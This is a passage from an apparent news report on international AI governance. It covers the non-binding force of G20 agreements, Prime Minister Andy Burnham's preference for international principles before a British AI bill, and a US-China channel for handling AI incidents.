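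G20 agreements do not bind companies, so each government would have to write the duty into its own law. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which could postpone a British mandate. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the United States and China, both G20 members, agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Days after the agreement, Trump said he saw little reason to cooperate further while the United States was ahead.
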